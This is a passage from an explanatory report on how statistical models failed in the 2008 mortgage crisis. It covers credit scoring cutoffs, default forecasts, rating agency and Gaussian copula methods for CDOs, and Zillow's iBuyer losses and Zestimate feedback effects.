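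In *Securitization and moral hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2014) dispute that reading. They trace the cutoff to underwriting guidelines that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote for lenders, and argue that lenders would have followed it whether or not they planned to sell the loans. The mortgage data partly support them, because lenders changed their screening at cutoffs where the chance of selling the loan did not change.

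Bubb and Kaufman also offer a simple model of why a lender might adopt such a line, in which a closer look at an applicant has a fixed cost. Suppose the check costs $300 and its expected benefit falls smoothly as the score rises, from $310 at 619 to $290 at 621. The lender will check the applicant at 619 but not the one at 621, so defaults jump at the line even if the lender keeps every loan.

According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and colleagues objected that the test wrongly pooled loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold as private-label bonds, and that the 620 rule applied only to low-documentation loans. If so, the chance of sale could jump at 620 for low-documentation private-label loans even if it was flat across the whole sample.

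Both sides agree that defaults jumped at the cutoff and that lenders looked less carefully at people above it, so a rule based on the score replaced some human checking. They disagree about whether lenders did so because they could sell the loans or because checking everyone was too expensive. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the cutoff provides no evidence about the effect of selling loans, and the case for that effect has to rest on other evidence, such as the trends that Rajan, Seru and Vig found. The test also covers only borrowers near the cutoff, so it could not show how many of the defaults in the crisis came from weaker screening.

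### What analysts knew in 2005

In 2008 Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, asked whether investors should have seen the defaults coming. They split the growth in foreclosures (f) over time (t) into two parts, using house prices (p):

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

The first part, df/dp, is how strongly foreclosures respond to a change in prices, and it is part of the default model. The second, dp/dt, is how prices change over time. An investor could have been wrong about either.

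They first checked whether the loans had visibly become riskier. Of the subprime loans made from 1999 to 2004, 4.60% defaulted within a year, against 9.28% of those made in 2005 and 2006. A model fitted to the earlier loans predicted that only 4.55% of the later ones would default, so the later loans looked no riskier on the recorded information. The later borrowers had less equity in their homes but a higher average FICO score, 615 against 607.

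Some of the recorded information was wrong. Loans with a reported LTV of exactly 80% defaulted more often than loans with slightly higher ratios, which suggests that many of these borrowers had a second mortgage that the data missed. Gerardi and colleagues found that these loans did not carry higher interest rates to make up for the risk.

Next they fitted models to the data an analyst would have had at the end of 2004, then supplied the house prices that actually followed. The models forecast a large rise in foreclosures from 2007, though smaller than the real one. Even a model fitted to data with almost no falling prices forecast a large rise, because its curve extended the pattern for small gains in equity to losses.

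The standard industry data understated the link between prices and foreclosures because they tracked loans rather than owners. If an owner borrowed in 2001, refinanced in 2003 and 2005, and lost the home in 2007, the data would show two successfully repaid mortgages and one default. Massachusetts property records avoided this problem by tracking each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure. They also covered the early 1990s, after prices in the state had fallen by more than 20%.

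Analysts at the big investment banks had reached similar conclusions without such data. Gerardi and colleagues read reports from five banks, which they did not identify individually. In August 2005, one bank set out five possible paths for house prices:

| Scenario | House price growth per year | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | 8% | 15% |
| Base | Slowing to 5% | 50% |
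| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then 5% | 15% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then 5% | 5% |

The bank predicted losses of 17.1% on bonds backed by 2005 loans in the meltdown scenario. House prices then fell slightly more than the scenario assumed, and by 2008 market prices implied losses of 17% to 22% on such bonds. The default model was therefore about right. But the bank gave the meltdown a probability of 5%, which added less than one percentage point to the expected loss, whereas a probability of 25% would have added more than four.

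Holding many subprime bonds would not have spread this risk, because they all depended on the same house prices. The bank's figures implied a 95% chance that none would melt down and a 5% chance that nearly all would.

Another bank's analysts published the relationship between past price growth and late payments across cities. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6% since borrowers took out their loans, 20% of loans were behind, compared with 2% in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88%. Extending that relationship to a 20% fall in prices would have predicted that 35% of loans would be behind by May 2008, close to the actual figure of 39%.

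Most analysts did not expect such a fall in house prices. In December 2005, one bank described a national decline as "remote" and noted that prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Analysts at another bank had already pointed out that this was true only before adjusting for inflation. S&P did test a severe fall, but it predicted less than half the losses that one of the banks did.

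Gerardi and colleagues conclude that investors understood the risk but misjudged its probability. The banks' reports are good evidence of what specialists knew but weaker evidence of what buyers believed, since a pension fund that chose bonds by their credit rating may never have read a scenario table. The banks also sold mortgage bonds, which gave them a commercial reason to call a collapse unlikely.

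### Dividing the blame between the model and the price forecast

Rajan, Seru and Vig provide the most direct way to divide the forecasting error. They repeated their forecasts with two improvements, first refitting the model each year on all earlier loans, and then adding the growth in house prices over the two years after each loan. No forecaster could have known that growth at the time. The figures are the average gap, in percentage points, between actual and predicted default rates:

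| Model | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, on 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted on all earlier loans | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with actual house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

For 2006 loans, keeping the model up to date removes about 40% of the original error, and knowing the path of house prices removes another 35%, leaving about a quarter. The pattern is similar for 2005 loans, but house prices account for less and a third of the error remains. Rajan and colleagues treat the remaining error as support for their account of lost soft information.

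Those unexplained defaults probably overstate how much lenders stopped noticing. The price data were state averages from the official index, which largely omitted homes with the riskiest loans. If prices of subprime borrowers' homes fell further than the index, falling prices caused some of those defaults. The data used to refit the models also included almost no price declines, so the models may have underestimated how much falling prices increase defaults.

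The Massachusetts test leaves a gap of similar size. Given actual house prices, a model fitted to owners who bought between 2000 and 2004 accounted for about 85% of foreclosures among subprime buyers from 2004 and 63% among those from 2005. Adding data back to 1990, including the earlier slump, made the forecasts worse. The model then explained only a third of foreclosures among the 2005 buyers, mainly because it gave too little weight to whether the lender was a subprime specialist. Few people had bought homes with subprime loans in the 1990s, so the older data contained little information about such buyers.

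Gerardi and colleagues offer two explanations for the foreclosures their models missed. Lenders may have lowered their standards in ways the data did not record, or the models may have measured the effect of falling prices poorly. The researchers wrote in 2008 that no research had separated the two, so any estimate of how much looser credit and falling prices each contributed is approximate.

How much the default model mattered also depended on which model an investor used. The bank with the meltdown scenario estimated the losses in that scenario well but gave it too low a probability, so its main error was the price forecast. An investor who relied on default rates from the late 1990s would have been badly wrong even about loans made in 2004, before prices fell. Better default models would have reduced that investor's error but could not have corrected the bank's price forecast.

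House prices rose and fell more in ZIP codes with many subprime and misreporting lenders, so loose credit may have caused part of the error that the table attributes to prices.

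## Rating models and the spread of losses

Most buyers of mortgage bonds never saw forecasts like the banks' 2005 price scenarios and relied on a credit rating instead. By some accounts, three agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch) issued about 98% of all ratings (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, 2011). Griffin's *Ten Years of Evidence* (2020) reports that about 88% of the money raised by private-label mortgage bonds before June 2007 went into tranches rated AAA. The agencies also rated securities that banks built from the lower tranches of those bonds, and made far larger errors on them.

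### How the agencies sized the AAA tranche

S&P and Fitch rate a bond by its chance of default. Moody's rates it by its expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the share of the money lost in a default. All three agencies ran statistical models on the loan tape.

MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011) reconstructs S&P's method from technical documents and 87 interviews, mostly with people who worked in these markets. S&P used its loan model to compare a pool with a benchmark pool of ordinary mortgages. To earn a AAA rating, a tranche had to withstand defaults on the scale of the Great Depression. If 10% of the benchmark loans would default in those conditions, perhaps 40% of subprime loans with high LTVs and little documentation would. If each default costs half the loan, the pool loses 20%, so the AAA tranche needs a cushion of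 about that size. The cushion in the New Century deal was 20.65%.

S&P's standard was severe, but the multiplier of four came from the loan tape, which the agencies did not check. If inflated appraisals and false incomes hid enough risk that the right multiplier was five, the pool would lose 25% in the same depression, and the cushion would be too thin even though S&P had followed its method exactly.

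Moody's subprime model generated 1,250 economic scenarios and predicted a mortgage pool's losses in each one. Roger Stein, who led the group that developed the model from 2005, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the group first estimated the model's parameters from past data, then changed them until the predicted losses matched the judgment of Moody's mortgage analysts. The group adjusted the losses again for Aaa ratings.

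Moody's had used the same number of scenarios in an earlier model for safer mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report found that house prices rose by about 4% a year on average across those scenarios, and that the model gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that staff at Moody's and S&P knew about looser lending standards, mortgage fraud and unsustainable house prices. Both companies began warning the public about the mortgage market as early as 2003, but neither changed its rating process enough to reflect the warnings. MacKenzie cites a study by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, which found that in subprime and similar deals, the share rated below AAA shrank by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007, after allowing for the quality of the loans. In a typical subprime deal, that would reduce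 the cushion protecting AAA investors from about 24% to 19%.

The mortgage bonds rated AAA mostly kept paying for the first few years. By July 2009, 0.10% of the AAA subprime tranches issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted, compared with 56% of the BBB tranches. But the agencies downgraded most AAA tranches to junk, and market prices fell much further than the defaults implied. According to Griffin, AAA tranches issued in 2007 lost about 75% of their price and had recovered to only half their original value by the end of 2013.

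### One shock across a whole pool

A rating depends on how many loans default together as well as on how many default on average. The standard model for this is the Gaussian copula. Its simplest version, which the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek developed for portfolios of company loans, gives each loan a hidden score:

X = −√ρ·z + √(1−ρ)·e

Here z is a shock that hits every borrower, such as a national fall in house prices, and a higher z is worse. The term e is the borrower's own luck, such as an illness or a lost job. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two loans. A loan defaults if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the average default probability of each loan and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

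For a given shock z, a loan defaults when

e < (Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ·z) / √(1−ρ)

In a very large pool, the borrowers' individual luck averages out. The share of loans that default is then the probability that e falls below that limit:

default rate given z = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ·z) / √(1−ρ))

If p = 5%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −1.645. For a shock so bad that a worse one has a 1 in 1,000 chance, z is 3.09. With ρ = 0.20, the expression in brackets is (−1.645 + 0.447 × 3.09) / 0.894, or −0.29, and the default rate is 38%.

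| Correlation ρ | Default rate in the 1-in-1,000 outcome | Pool loss if each default costs half the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | About 16% | About 8% |
| 0.20 | About 38% | About 19% |

The average default rate is 5% in every row. To survive the 1-in-1,000 outcome, the top tranche would need a cushion of 2.5% if the loans were independent and 19% if their correlation was 0.20. The share of the pool that can be rated AAA therefore depends largely on the correlation, which nobody can observe directly.

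The agencies adopted CDO rating software based on this approach between 2001 and 2004. When an agency revised its software, the cushions on all the new deals it rated could change. When S&P introduced new default and correlation assumptions around early 2006, the AAA cushion for one five-year portfolio of corporate debt fell from 4.70% to 3.20%, according to *S&P's New CDO Rating Model* in GlobalCapital.

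### CDOs made of mezzanine tranches

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools bonds or loans and issues tranches against them. The first CDOs pooled company debt. From about 2000, banks increasingly pooled tranches of mortgage bonds instead, especially the mezzanine tranches rated around BBB, which had been the hardest to sell. Banks could turn most of a pool of BBB tranches into new AAA tranches.

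The danger comes from how thin the mezzanine tranches are. In the New Century deal, the tranches rated BBB+ to BBB- absorbed losses between 3.10% and 6.55% of the mortgage pool. Suppose that a CDO bought the same slice of many similar deals and gave its own AAA tranches a cushion of 30%. If every pool had the same losses, and surplus interest absorbed none of them, the results would be:

| Loss on the mortgages | Loss on the BBB slices | Loss on the CDO's AAA tranches | Loss on the original AAA tranches |
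|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 55% | 36% | 0% |
| 6% | 84% | 77% | 0% |
| 7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If mortgage losses turn out three percentage points higher than forecast, a CDO's AAA tranches can be worthless rather than safe. By the autumn of 2007, Ashcraft and Schuermann were projecting losses of 8.58% on the New Century pool.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, simulated the effect with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half their money after a default. Each pool had a junior tranche for the first 6% of losses, a mezzanine tranche for losses from 6% to 12%, and a senior tranche for the rest. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches, each rated at the bottom of the BBB range, and divided that pool in the same way. Even the new mezzanine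 tranche earned a AAA rating. They then raised the bonds' default probability and left everything else unchanged:

| Default probability of the bonds | Senior tranche, first round | Mezzanine tranche, second round | Senior tranche, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | AAA | BBB range | AAA |
| 10% | A range | Below the rating scale | AAA |
| 12.5% | BBB range | Below the rating scale | B range |

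A rise in default probability from 5% to 7.5% would barely change the bonds' rating, but it would take the second-round mezzanine tranche from AAA almost to junk. At 10%, that tranche loses half its expected payoff. An error in correlation has a similar effect. When Coval and colleagues raised it from 0.20 to 0.60, the tranche's expected payoff fell by 25%. Judging by their baseline results, their 0.20 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.04 in the formula above.

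The simulation probably understates the problem for mortgages. Coval and colleagues assumed that defaults in one pool were independent of defaults in another, which is why the second round of pooling could produce such high ratings. But subprime pools all depended on the same national housing market.

### Why the mortgage and CDO teams counted diversification twice

In MacKenzie's account, the agencies missed this risk partly because separate teams rated mortgage bonds and CDOs. The mortgage team dealt with shared risk through its depression scenario, and its models contained almost no explicit correlation. The CDO team had learned its methods on company debt. When it rated CDOs made of mortgage bonds, it accepted the mortgage team's ratings and treated the bonds much as it would have treated company bonds.

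Pooling reduces risk only when the assets can fail for separate reasons. A company bond can fail because of one firm's bad management, so a pool of 100 companies is safer than one company. A mortgage bond already contains thousands of loans from many states, so most of the local risk has averaged out before the CDO team sees it. The remaining risk is mainly national, and pooling such bonds does little to reduce it. The mortgage team gave credit for diversification when it rated the bonds, and the CDO team gave credit for it again.

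CDO rating teams gave credit for diversification through the correlation they assumed between bonds. S&P used 0.3 for mortgage bonds of the same type. It had first chosen that number in 2001 for companies in the same industry, partly because it gave results similar to an older rule of thumb. Moody's estimates were also close to 0.3. Fitch used figures up to 0.55, but its software calculated defaults year by year in a way that may have offset the difference. Fitch rated about 65% of CDOs before 2004 and about 15% in 2006 and 2007, while S&P and Moody's each rated 85% to 95%.

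Assuming a low correlation between losses on different mortgage pools did not look careless at the time. One S&P estimate, based on data from 1995 to 2002, put the correlation between pairs of American pools at only 0.06. But those years included no national fall in house prices, so the data could not show how closely losses would move together during one.

The same formula shows how much depended on the figure of 0.3. In June 2006 S&P's CDO software gave a BBB mortgage bond a 0.488% chance of defaulting within three years. With that p, the share of BBB bonds defaulting in the 1-in-1,000 outcome is:

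| Correlation between the bonds | BBB bonds defaulting |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 66% |

By July 2009, 56% of the BBB subprime tranches issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. Under S&P's assumed default rate of 0.488%, the chance of an outcome at least that bad is about one in three million at a correlation of 0.3, and about one in 700 at 0.8. Even odds of one in 700 are hard to accept as an explanation, so the assumed default rate was probably also far too low. S&P had derived it by scaling down default rates on company debt to fit a short record in which few mortgage bonds had defaulted.

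Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one rating agency, out of curiosity, applied Vasicek's model directly to the mortgages behind the bonds to work out how often pairs of BBB tranches would fail together. They got a correlation of about 0.8. They never wrote it up because their method was simple and rating CDOs of these tranches was not their responsibility. One of MacKenzie's interviewees thought that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made CDOs of mezzanine tranches unprofitable to create.

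Analysts routinely did this kind of check on CDOs made from other CDOs of corporate debt, where one team handled both stages. They merged the underlying companies into one pool and rated that pool. The check made these deals less profitable, and the market for them stayed small.

### Adjustments outside the CDO model

The agencies did not always follow their CDO models. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) uses one major agency's records on 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 to compare the size of the AAA tranche under the agency's model with the size it approved. A draft of the paper (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that 84% of the adjustments were upward, and that on average they added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share.

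| CDOs grouped by the model's AAA share | AAA share under the model | AAA share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | About 85% | 85.3% |

The largest upward adjustments went to the CDOs that were riskiest according to the model. The manager's experience, insurance and other protections did not explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. If the agency had made the adjustments because it knew something favorable that its model omitted, those CDOs should have held up at least as well as the others.

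Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's AA default standard. With the adjustments and the looser standard combined, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. In their 2009 draft, they estimated the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion across the 916 deals.

Their evidence comes from one agency, and the records do not show why its staff made each change. Griffin, whose firms work on mortgage litigation, cites later research which found that agencies adjusted ratings to match their competitors. The company arranging a CDO chose and paid the agencies, and could run their software in advance to see how large a AAA tranche it would get. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that regulators had found no evidence that the agency lowered its standards to please issuers. An agency could also have drifted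 towards its competitors' ratings without anyone deciding to please a client. Either way, people overruled the model and got worse results than if they had followed it.

### The argument over the formula

In a 2009 *Wired* article, the journalist Felix Salmon called the Gaussian copula "the formula that killed Wall Street". The charge has some basis, because the formula reduces the ways borrowers can default together to one number, and its bell curve makes extreme joint defaults rare in the model. *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing* (Luo, Tang and Wang, 2009) attributes part of the mispricing of CDOs to badly specified models and part to the short history of data on the underlying assets.

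In 2014 MacKenzie and Taylor Spears, who had interviewed the people who built and used these models, argued that bankers did not simply believe in a formula. MacKenzie's earlier evidence also weakens the case against the formula. The specialists who found a correlation of 0.8 had applied the oldest and simplest version of the Gaussian copula to the mortgages themselves, and the result was a warning. The agencies used the same software to rate CDOs of company debt, and those CDOs did not fail on the same scale, although MacKenzie attributes this partly to luck in the kinds of company that were borrowing.

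The evidence therefore points more to the inputs and the division of work than to the mathematics. A better formula would still have needed a default probability and a correlation for bonds that had never been through a national fall in prices. The formula did contribute in one way, by letting a team with no experience of mortgages rate mortgage securities, because its only inputs for a bond were the rating, the type and a few parameters.

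### From wrong ratings to failing institutions

A wrong rating does not by itself bring down a bank. It took several further steps, and only some of them involved models.

Losses first spread through the shared loan tape, whose data was not adequately checked. The rating models then added their own errors. S&P and Moody's, which together rated most CDOs, used similar methods and nearly the same correlation assumption.

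Laws and contracts gave the ratings their force. MacKenzie cites a count of more than 100 federal laws and 50 regulations that incorporated credit ratings, and a survey finding that 74% of American fund managers worked under a minimum-rating rule. Banks could also hold much less capital against highly rated securities. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that such rules pressured the agencies to issue inflated ratings. One of MacKenzie's interviewees described investors who agreed that a security deserved BBB but welcomed its AAA rating because it lowered their capital requirement.

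Ratings also encouraged investors to compare securities that carried different kinds of risk. A company can fail in a good year because of its own mistakes, but a AAA CDO tranche fails mainly when the whole economy does badly, which is when investors can least afford the loss. Investors should therefore demand a higher return on the tranche than on a company bond with the same rating, even if both ratings are equally accurate. *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (2012) finds that the fair return on CDO tranches is much higher than on company bonds with the same rating.

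The demand for CDOs then removed a check on lending. Traditional buyers of BBB mortgage tranches often examined the loan tape, sometimes for up to a week, and could refuse a deal unless the lender changed the pool. By 2006 CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB subprime tranches. Their managers sometimes had less than a day to look at the loans. They earned fees only if they completed the deal, so although they could avoid a few poor lenders, they had to buy something. MacKenzie considers it plausible, though unproven, that losing the careful buyers encouraged looser lending.

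Credit default swaps increased the losses. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular premium and the other pays out if a named bond defaults. A CDO could sell this protection instead of buying bonds, so one BBB tranche could cause losses for several investors. Swaps and repeated purchases turned about $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds into $140 billion of CDO collateral.

The largest and supposedly safest CDO tranches paid only about 0.25 percentage points more than the benchmark interest rate, and few outside investors wanted them. Banks such as Merrill Lynch and Citigroup kept many of the tranches they created. Others bought protection from the insurer AIG. The Swiss bank UBS held about $15 billion of such tranches insured against default, which on typical terms earned roughly $7.5 million a year. Much of the mortgage risk that the system was supposed to spread around the world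 ended up in large banks and insurers that had borrowed heavily.

A trade at Morgan Stanley shows that people could predict the mortgage crash and still lose heavily because of the CDO ratings. In 2006 a group of its traders held protection on $2 billion of BBB mortgage tranches, which they expected to default. To cover the premiums, they sold protection on about $16 billion of AAA CDO tranches, but those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB tranche. They were right about the mortgages, but the trade lost about $9 billion. MacKenzie believes the bank's corporate debt section, whose traders worked with correlation every day, would never have allowed a position of that size.

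Some banks avoided the losses. In about 2006, Goldman Sachs began to model these CDOs down to the underlying mortgages and got more pessimistic results than the agencies. It sold or hedged its mortgage positions several months before the crisis. MacKenzie could not establish whether the modeling influenced that decision.

Losses became public in early 2007, when a new index of subprime bond prices, the ABX, fell sharply. By January nearly 10% of subprime loans were delinquent, 68% more than a year earlier, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In June Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of CDOs from two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns and found that it could sell them for only about 20% of face value. The mass downgrades began in July. The subcommittee's staff wrote that, perhaps more than any other single event, they were "the immediate trigger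 for the financial crisis" (Insurance Journal, 2011). The ABX and the Bear Stearns funds had fallen before the downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades spread a collapse that had already begun.

The downgrades mattered because many rules depended on the ratings. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of mortgage and consumer debt, including 14% of those that began as AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch arranged that year, 27 fell to junk. Investors that could hold only investment-grade bonds might have to sell at the same time as others under similar rules.

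Borrowing forced further sales. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of capital and $95 billion of debt, holds $100 billion of securities, and must keep its assets at no more than 20 times its capital. If the securities lose 2% of their value, its capital falls to $3 billion. The bank can now hold only $60 billion of assets, so it must sell $38 billion of securities or raise new capital. If several banks sell the same kind of security, the price falls further and each has to sell again. This feedback loop can occur without any model if banks hold the same securities, have debt and face a limit on borrowing.

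Accounting rules quickly brought the lower prices onto banks' books. Many banks had to value their holdings at market prices, and auditors pressed them to use the ABX. Critics said that the index was thinly traded and open to manipulation. They also argued that it could help cause the defaults it implied, because write-downs led banks to stop lending, which left subprime borrowers unable to refinance. Supporters replied that market prices revealed losses that the banks would otherwise have hidden.

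The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2008 that CDOs backed mainly by mortgage bonds would lose $290 billion, the largest single category in total crisis losses of $1.4 trillion. At least half of the $290 billion fell on banks and another 20% to 25% on insurers. The reported write-downs on these CDOs were:

| Institution | Write-downs on CDOs |
|---|---|
| Citigroup | $34.1 billion |
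| AIG | $33.2 billion |
| Merrill Lynch | $26.1 billion |
| UBS | $21.9 billion |
| Ambac (bond insurer) | $11.1 billion |
| Bank of America | $9.1 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | $7.8 billion |

These CDOs accounted for about 62% of Citigroup's losses and half of AIG's. Across the major institutions, write-downs on the CDOs were about two and a half times the write-downs on mortgage bonds.

Rating models had much less to do with some other failures. CDOs played only a small part in the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Lehman and the British bank HBOS lost money mainly through old-fashioned reckless lending, particularly on commercial property.

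## Home valuation models since the crisis

Before 2008 lenders mostly used AVMs to check other people's valuations. Since then some companies have relied on them much more directly. The property website Zillow used price models to buy thousands of houses, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now accept many loans without an appraisal.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow publishes the Zestimate, a free online estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it also began buying houses through a business called Zillow Offers. Owners who wanted a quick sale could ask for a cash offer. If they accepted, Zillow bought the house, repaired it and tried to resell it within months. The industry calls such companies iBuyers, short for instant buyers.

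In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow's managers wrote that they had wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". They meant to earn a margin on each resale without betting on rising prices. But a company that holds a house for months bears the risk that its price will change, so the plan depended on forecasting what each house would sell for.

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow (2021) wrote down its stock of homes by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy, and announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, and cut a quarter of its staff. Zillow later reported that the segment that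 included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax over the full year, while its website business earned $545 million.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the forecasts, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Investors suing the company blame its managers. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group*, a 2024 ruling by the Western District of Washington, sets out their allegations. They allege that Zillow wanted to buy 5,000 homes a month and was falling behind other iBuyers, so it started a program called Project Ketchup, in which purchasing managers added "overlays" that raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, the investors say this followed a missed buying target in June 2021, when the algorithms had been "under-modeling" the rise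 in house prices.

The investors also allege that Zillow had already removed a human check. Specialist analysts originally had a say in each offer, but in February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as its opening offer in some markets, without input from a pricing expert, according to an earlier ruling, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022). If both claims are right, Zillow replaced people who looked at individual houses with people who raised offers across the board to meet a volume target.

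Both accounts fit the company's filings. An algorithm that lags a rising market produces offers that are too low, which gives managers reason to raise them. If they keep the increase after the market slows, the offers become too high. The size of the losses is also consistent with the investors' account. According to The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home flipping business* (2022), Zillow lost about $25,000 on each home it sold, before interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow had offered about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. A $25,000 loss on a $400,000 home is about 6%, so an overlay of 7% would account for all of it. But 7% was the maximum, and other costs may have added to the loss. No court has tested the investors' claims, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists the trial for September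 2027.

### Sellers who know more than the model

An iBuyer can lose money through adverse selection even if its model is right on average, because sellers know things about their homes that the model does not capture. Suppose the model values two houses at $400,000, but one has a new kitchen and is worth $420,000, while the other has a failing drain and is worth $380,000. If the company offers $400,000 for each, only the owner of the second house accepts.

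In *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied iBuyers with data from 2013 to 2018, before Zillow's losses. They found that the companies chose places where houses sold easily and AVMs had small errors, which suggests that they knew about the problem. A quick offer attracts sellers, but it leaves little time to find out what the algorithm has missed. In the paper's market model, which is built around this trade-off, adverse selection is worse where houses are hard to resell.

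For a rough estimate of the size, suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 10%, and owners know exactly what their homes are worth and accept any offer at or above that value.

| Offer on a home the model values at $400,000 | Owners who accept | Average overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 50% | 8% ($32,000) |
| $428,000 (7% higher) | 76% | 11% ($44,500) |

Raising the offers by 7% lets the company buy 50% more homes but increases the loss on each. Lowering the offers reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, because the owners who still accept have homes worth even less. In this example, the company can make money only if sellers will accept a lower price for speed and certainty. Many will, and iBuyers also inspect the houses before closing, so actual losses should be smaller than in this example.

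### Why the loss stayed inside one company

Zillow's loss was about a fortieth of what Citigroup wrote down on CDOs, and it fell almost entirely on Zillow and its shareholders. Zillow owned the houses, so a fall in their value reduced its own capital first. It had $3.2 billion in cash and investments at the end of September 2021. Other investors did not hold layers of securities whose ratings depended on Zillow's offers.

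Zillow's mistake also came to light quickly, because it had to sell its houses within months and each sale showed whether it had paid too much. A lender that overvalued a house in 2003 might not have found out for years. Zillow stopped buying after one very bad quarter, though by then it had added more than 6,600 homes to its stock.

Other iBuyers set their offers with their own models, so Zillow's overlays did not raise their bids directly. The loss could have spread mainly through the sale of Zillow's houses, since 7,000 discounted homes could have become comparable sales for their neighbours. That does not seem to have happened on a large scale. In its letter to shareholders, Zillow (2022) reported selling homes faster and at better margins than it had projected, and by February it had sold or agreed to sell more than 85% of the remaining homes.

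The market helped too. House prices had soared during the pandemic, and Zillow sold its houses while demand was strong. If prices had fallen by a quarter, every company holding houses would have lost money whichever model it used, because separate models protect companies from one another's mistakes but not from a fall in the whole market.

### Do published estimates move prices?

Zillow still publishes the Zestimate, and far more people see it than ever sold a house to Zillow. If buyers and sellers base their negotiations on the estimate, its errors can affect sale prices and, through them, later estimates.

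The effect of automated estimates on listings and sales is hard to measure because a house with a high estimate may simply be a better house. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation*, used the dates on which Zillow changed its algorithm, since those changes moved a home's estimate even though the home itself was the same. They found that listing and sale outcomes responded significantly to the algorithm changes. Zillow then quickly updated its estimates for homes that were listed or sold and for comparable homes nearby, creating a feedback loop.

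In *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, Yu found the same response in the sale prices of 120,482 Philadelphia-area homes sold between May 2017 and May 2019. People relied on the Zestimate more when their own information made it harder to agree on a price.

The danger of the loop depends on whether errors grow or fade. Suppose an estimate is 10% too high, half of that error passes into the sale price, and half of the error in the sale price passes into the next estimate. The next estimate is then 2.5% too high, and the one after that about 0.6%. In general, an initial error e becomes e × (s × k)ⁿ after n sales, where s and k are the two shares. This fits the simulations by Fu and colleagues, in which disturbances were short-lived. An earlier version of their study also found no evidence that the Zestimate spread the shock of the March 2020 pandemic emergency. They thought the likely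 explanation was that Zillow had built in safeguards and that people trusted the estimates less when sales contradicted them.

The feedback loop between appraisals and prices before 2008 was more dangerous because appraisers added a new upward error at each sale. An algorithm with a lasting bias would do the same. The simulations are therefore less reassuring about a bias that Zillow never corrects than about one-off errors.

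The loop can also inflate Zillow's accuracy figures, because the Zestimate takes the asking price into account once a home is listed. Legally Sociable's *It might not matter how wrong Zillow's price estimates are* (2024), which quotes a news report, gives figures for Austin, where about 94% of listed homes sold within 10% of the last Zestimate but only about 66% sold within 10% of a second estimate that ignored the listing. Appraisers who knew the contract price also tended to match it, and in both cases the agreement is weak evidence that the price was right.

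Published estimates may still do more good than harm. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* concludes that they help both buyers and sellers, because a seller with a better idea of a home's value can wait for the right buyer. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the researchers studied more than 4,000 homes listed in 140 Pittsburgh neighbourhoods in 2019 and estimated that the Zestimate raised buyers' gains by 5.4% and sellers' profits by 4.2%. But their model assumed that the Zestimate was unbiased, so it could not measure the harm from a bias that many estimates share.

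### Mortgages without an appraisal

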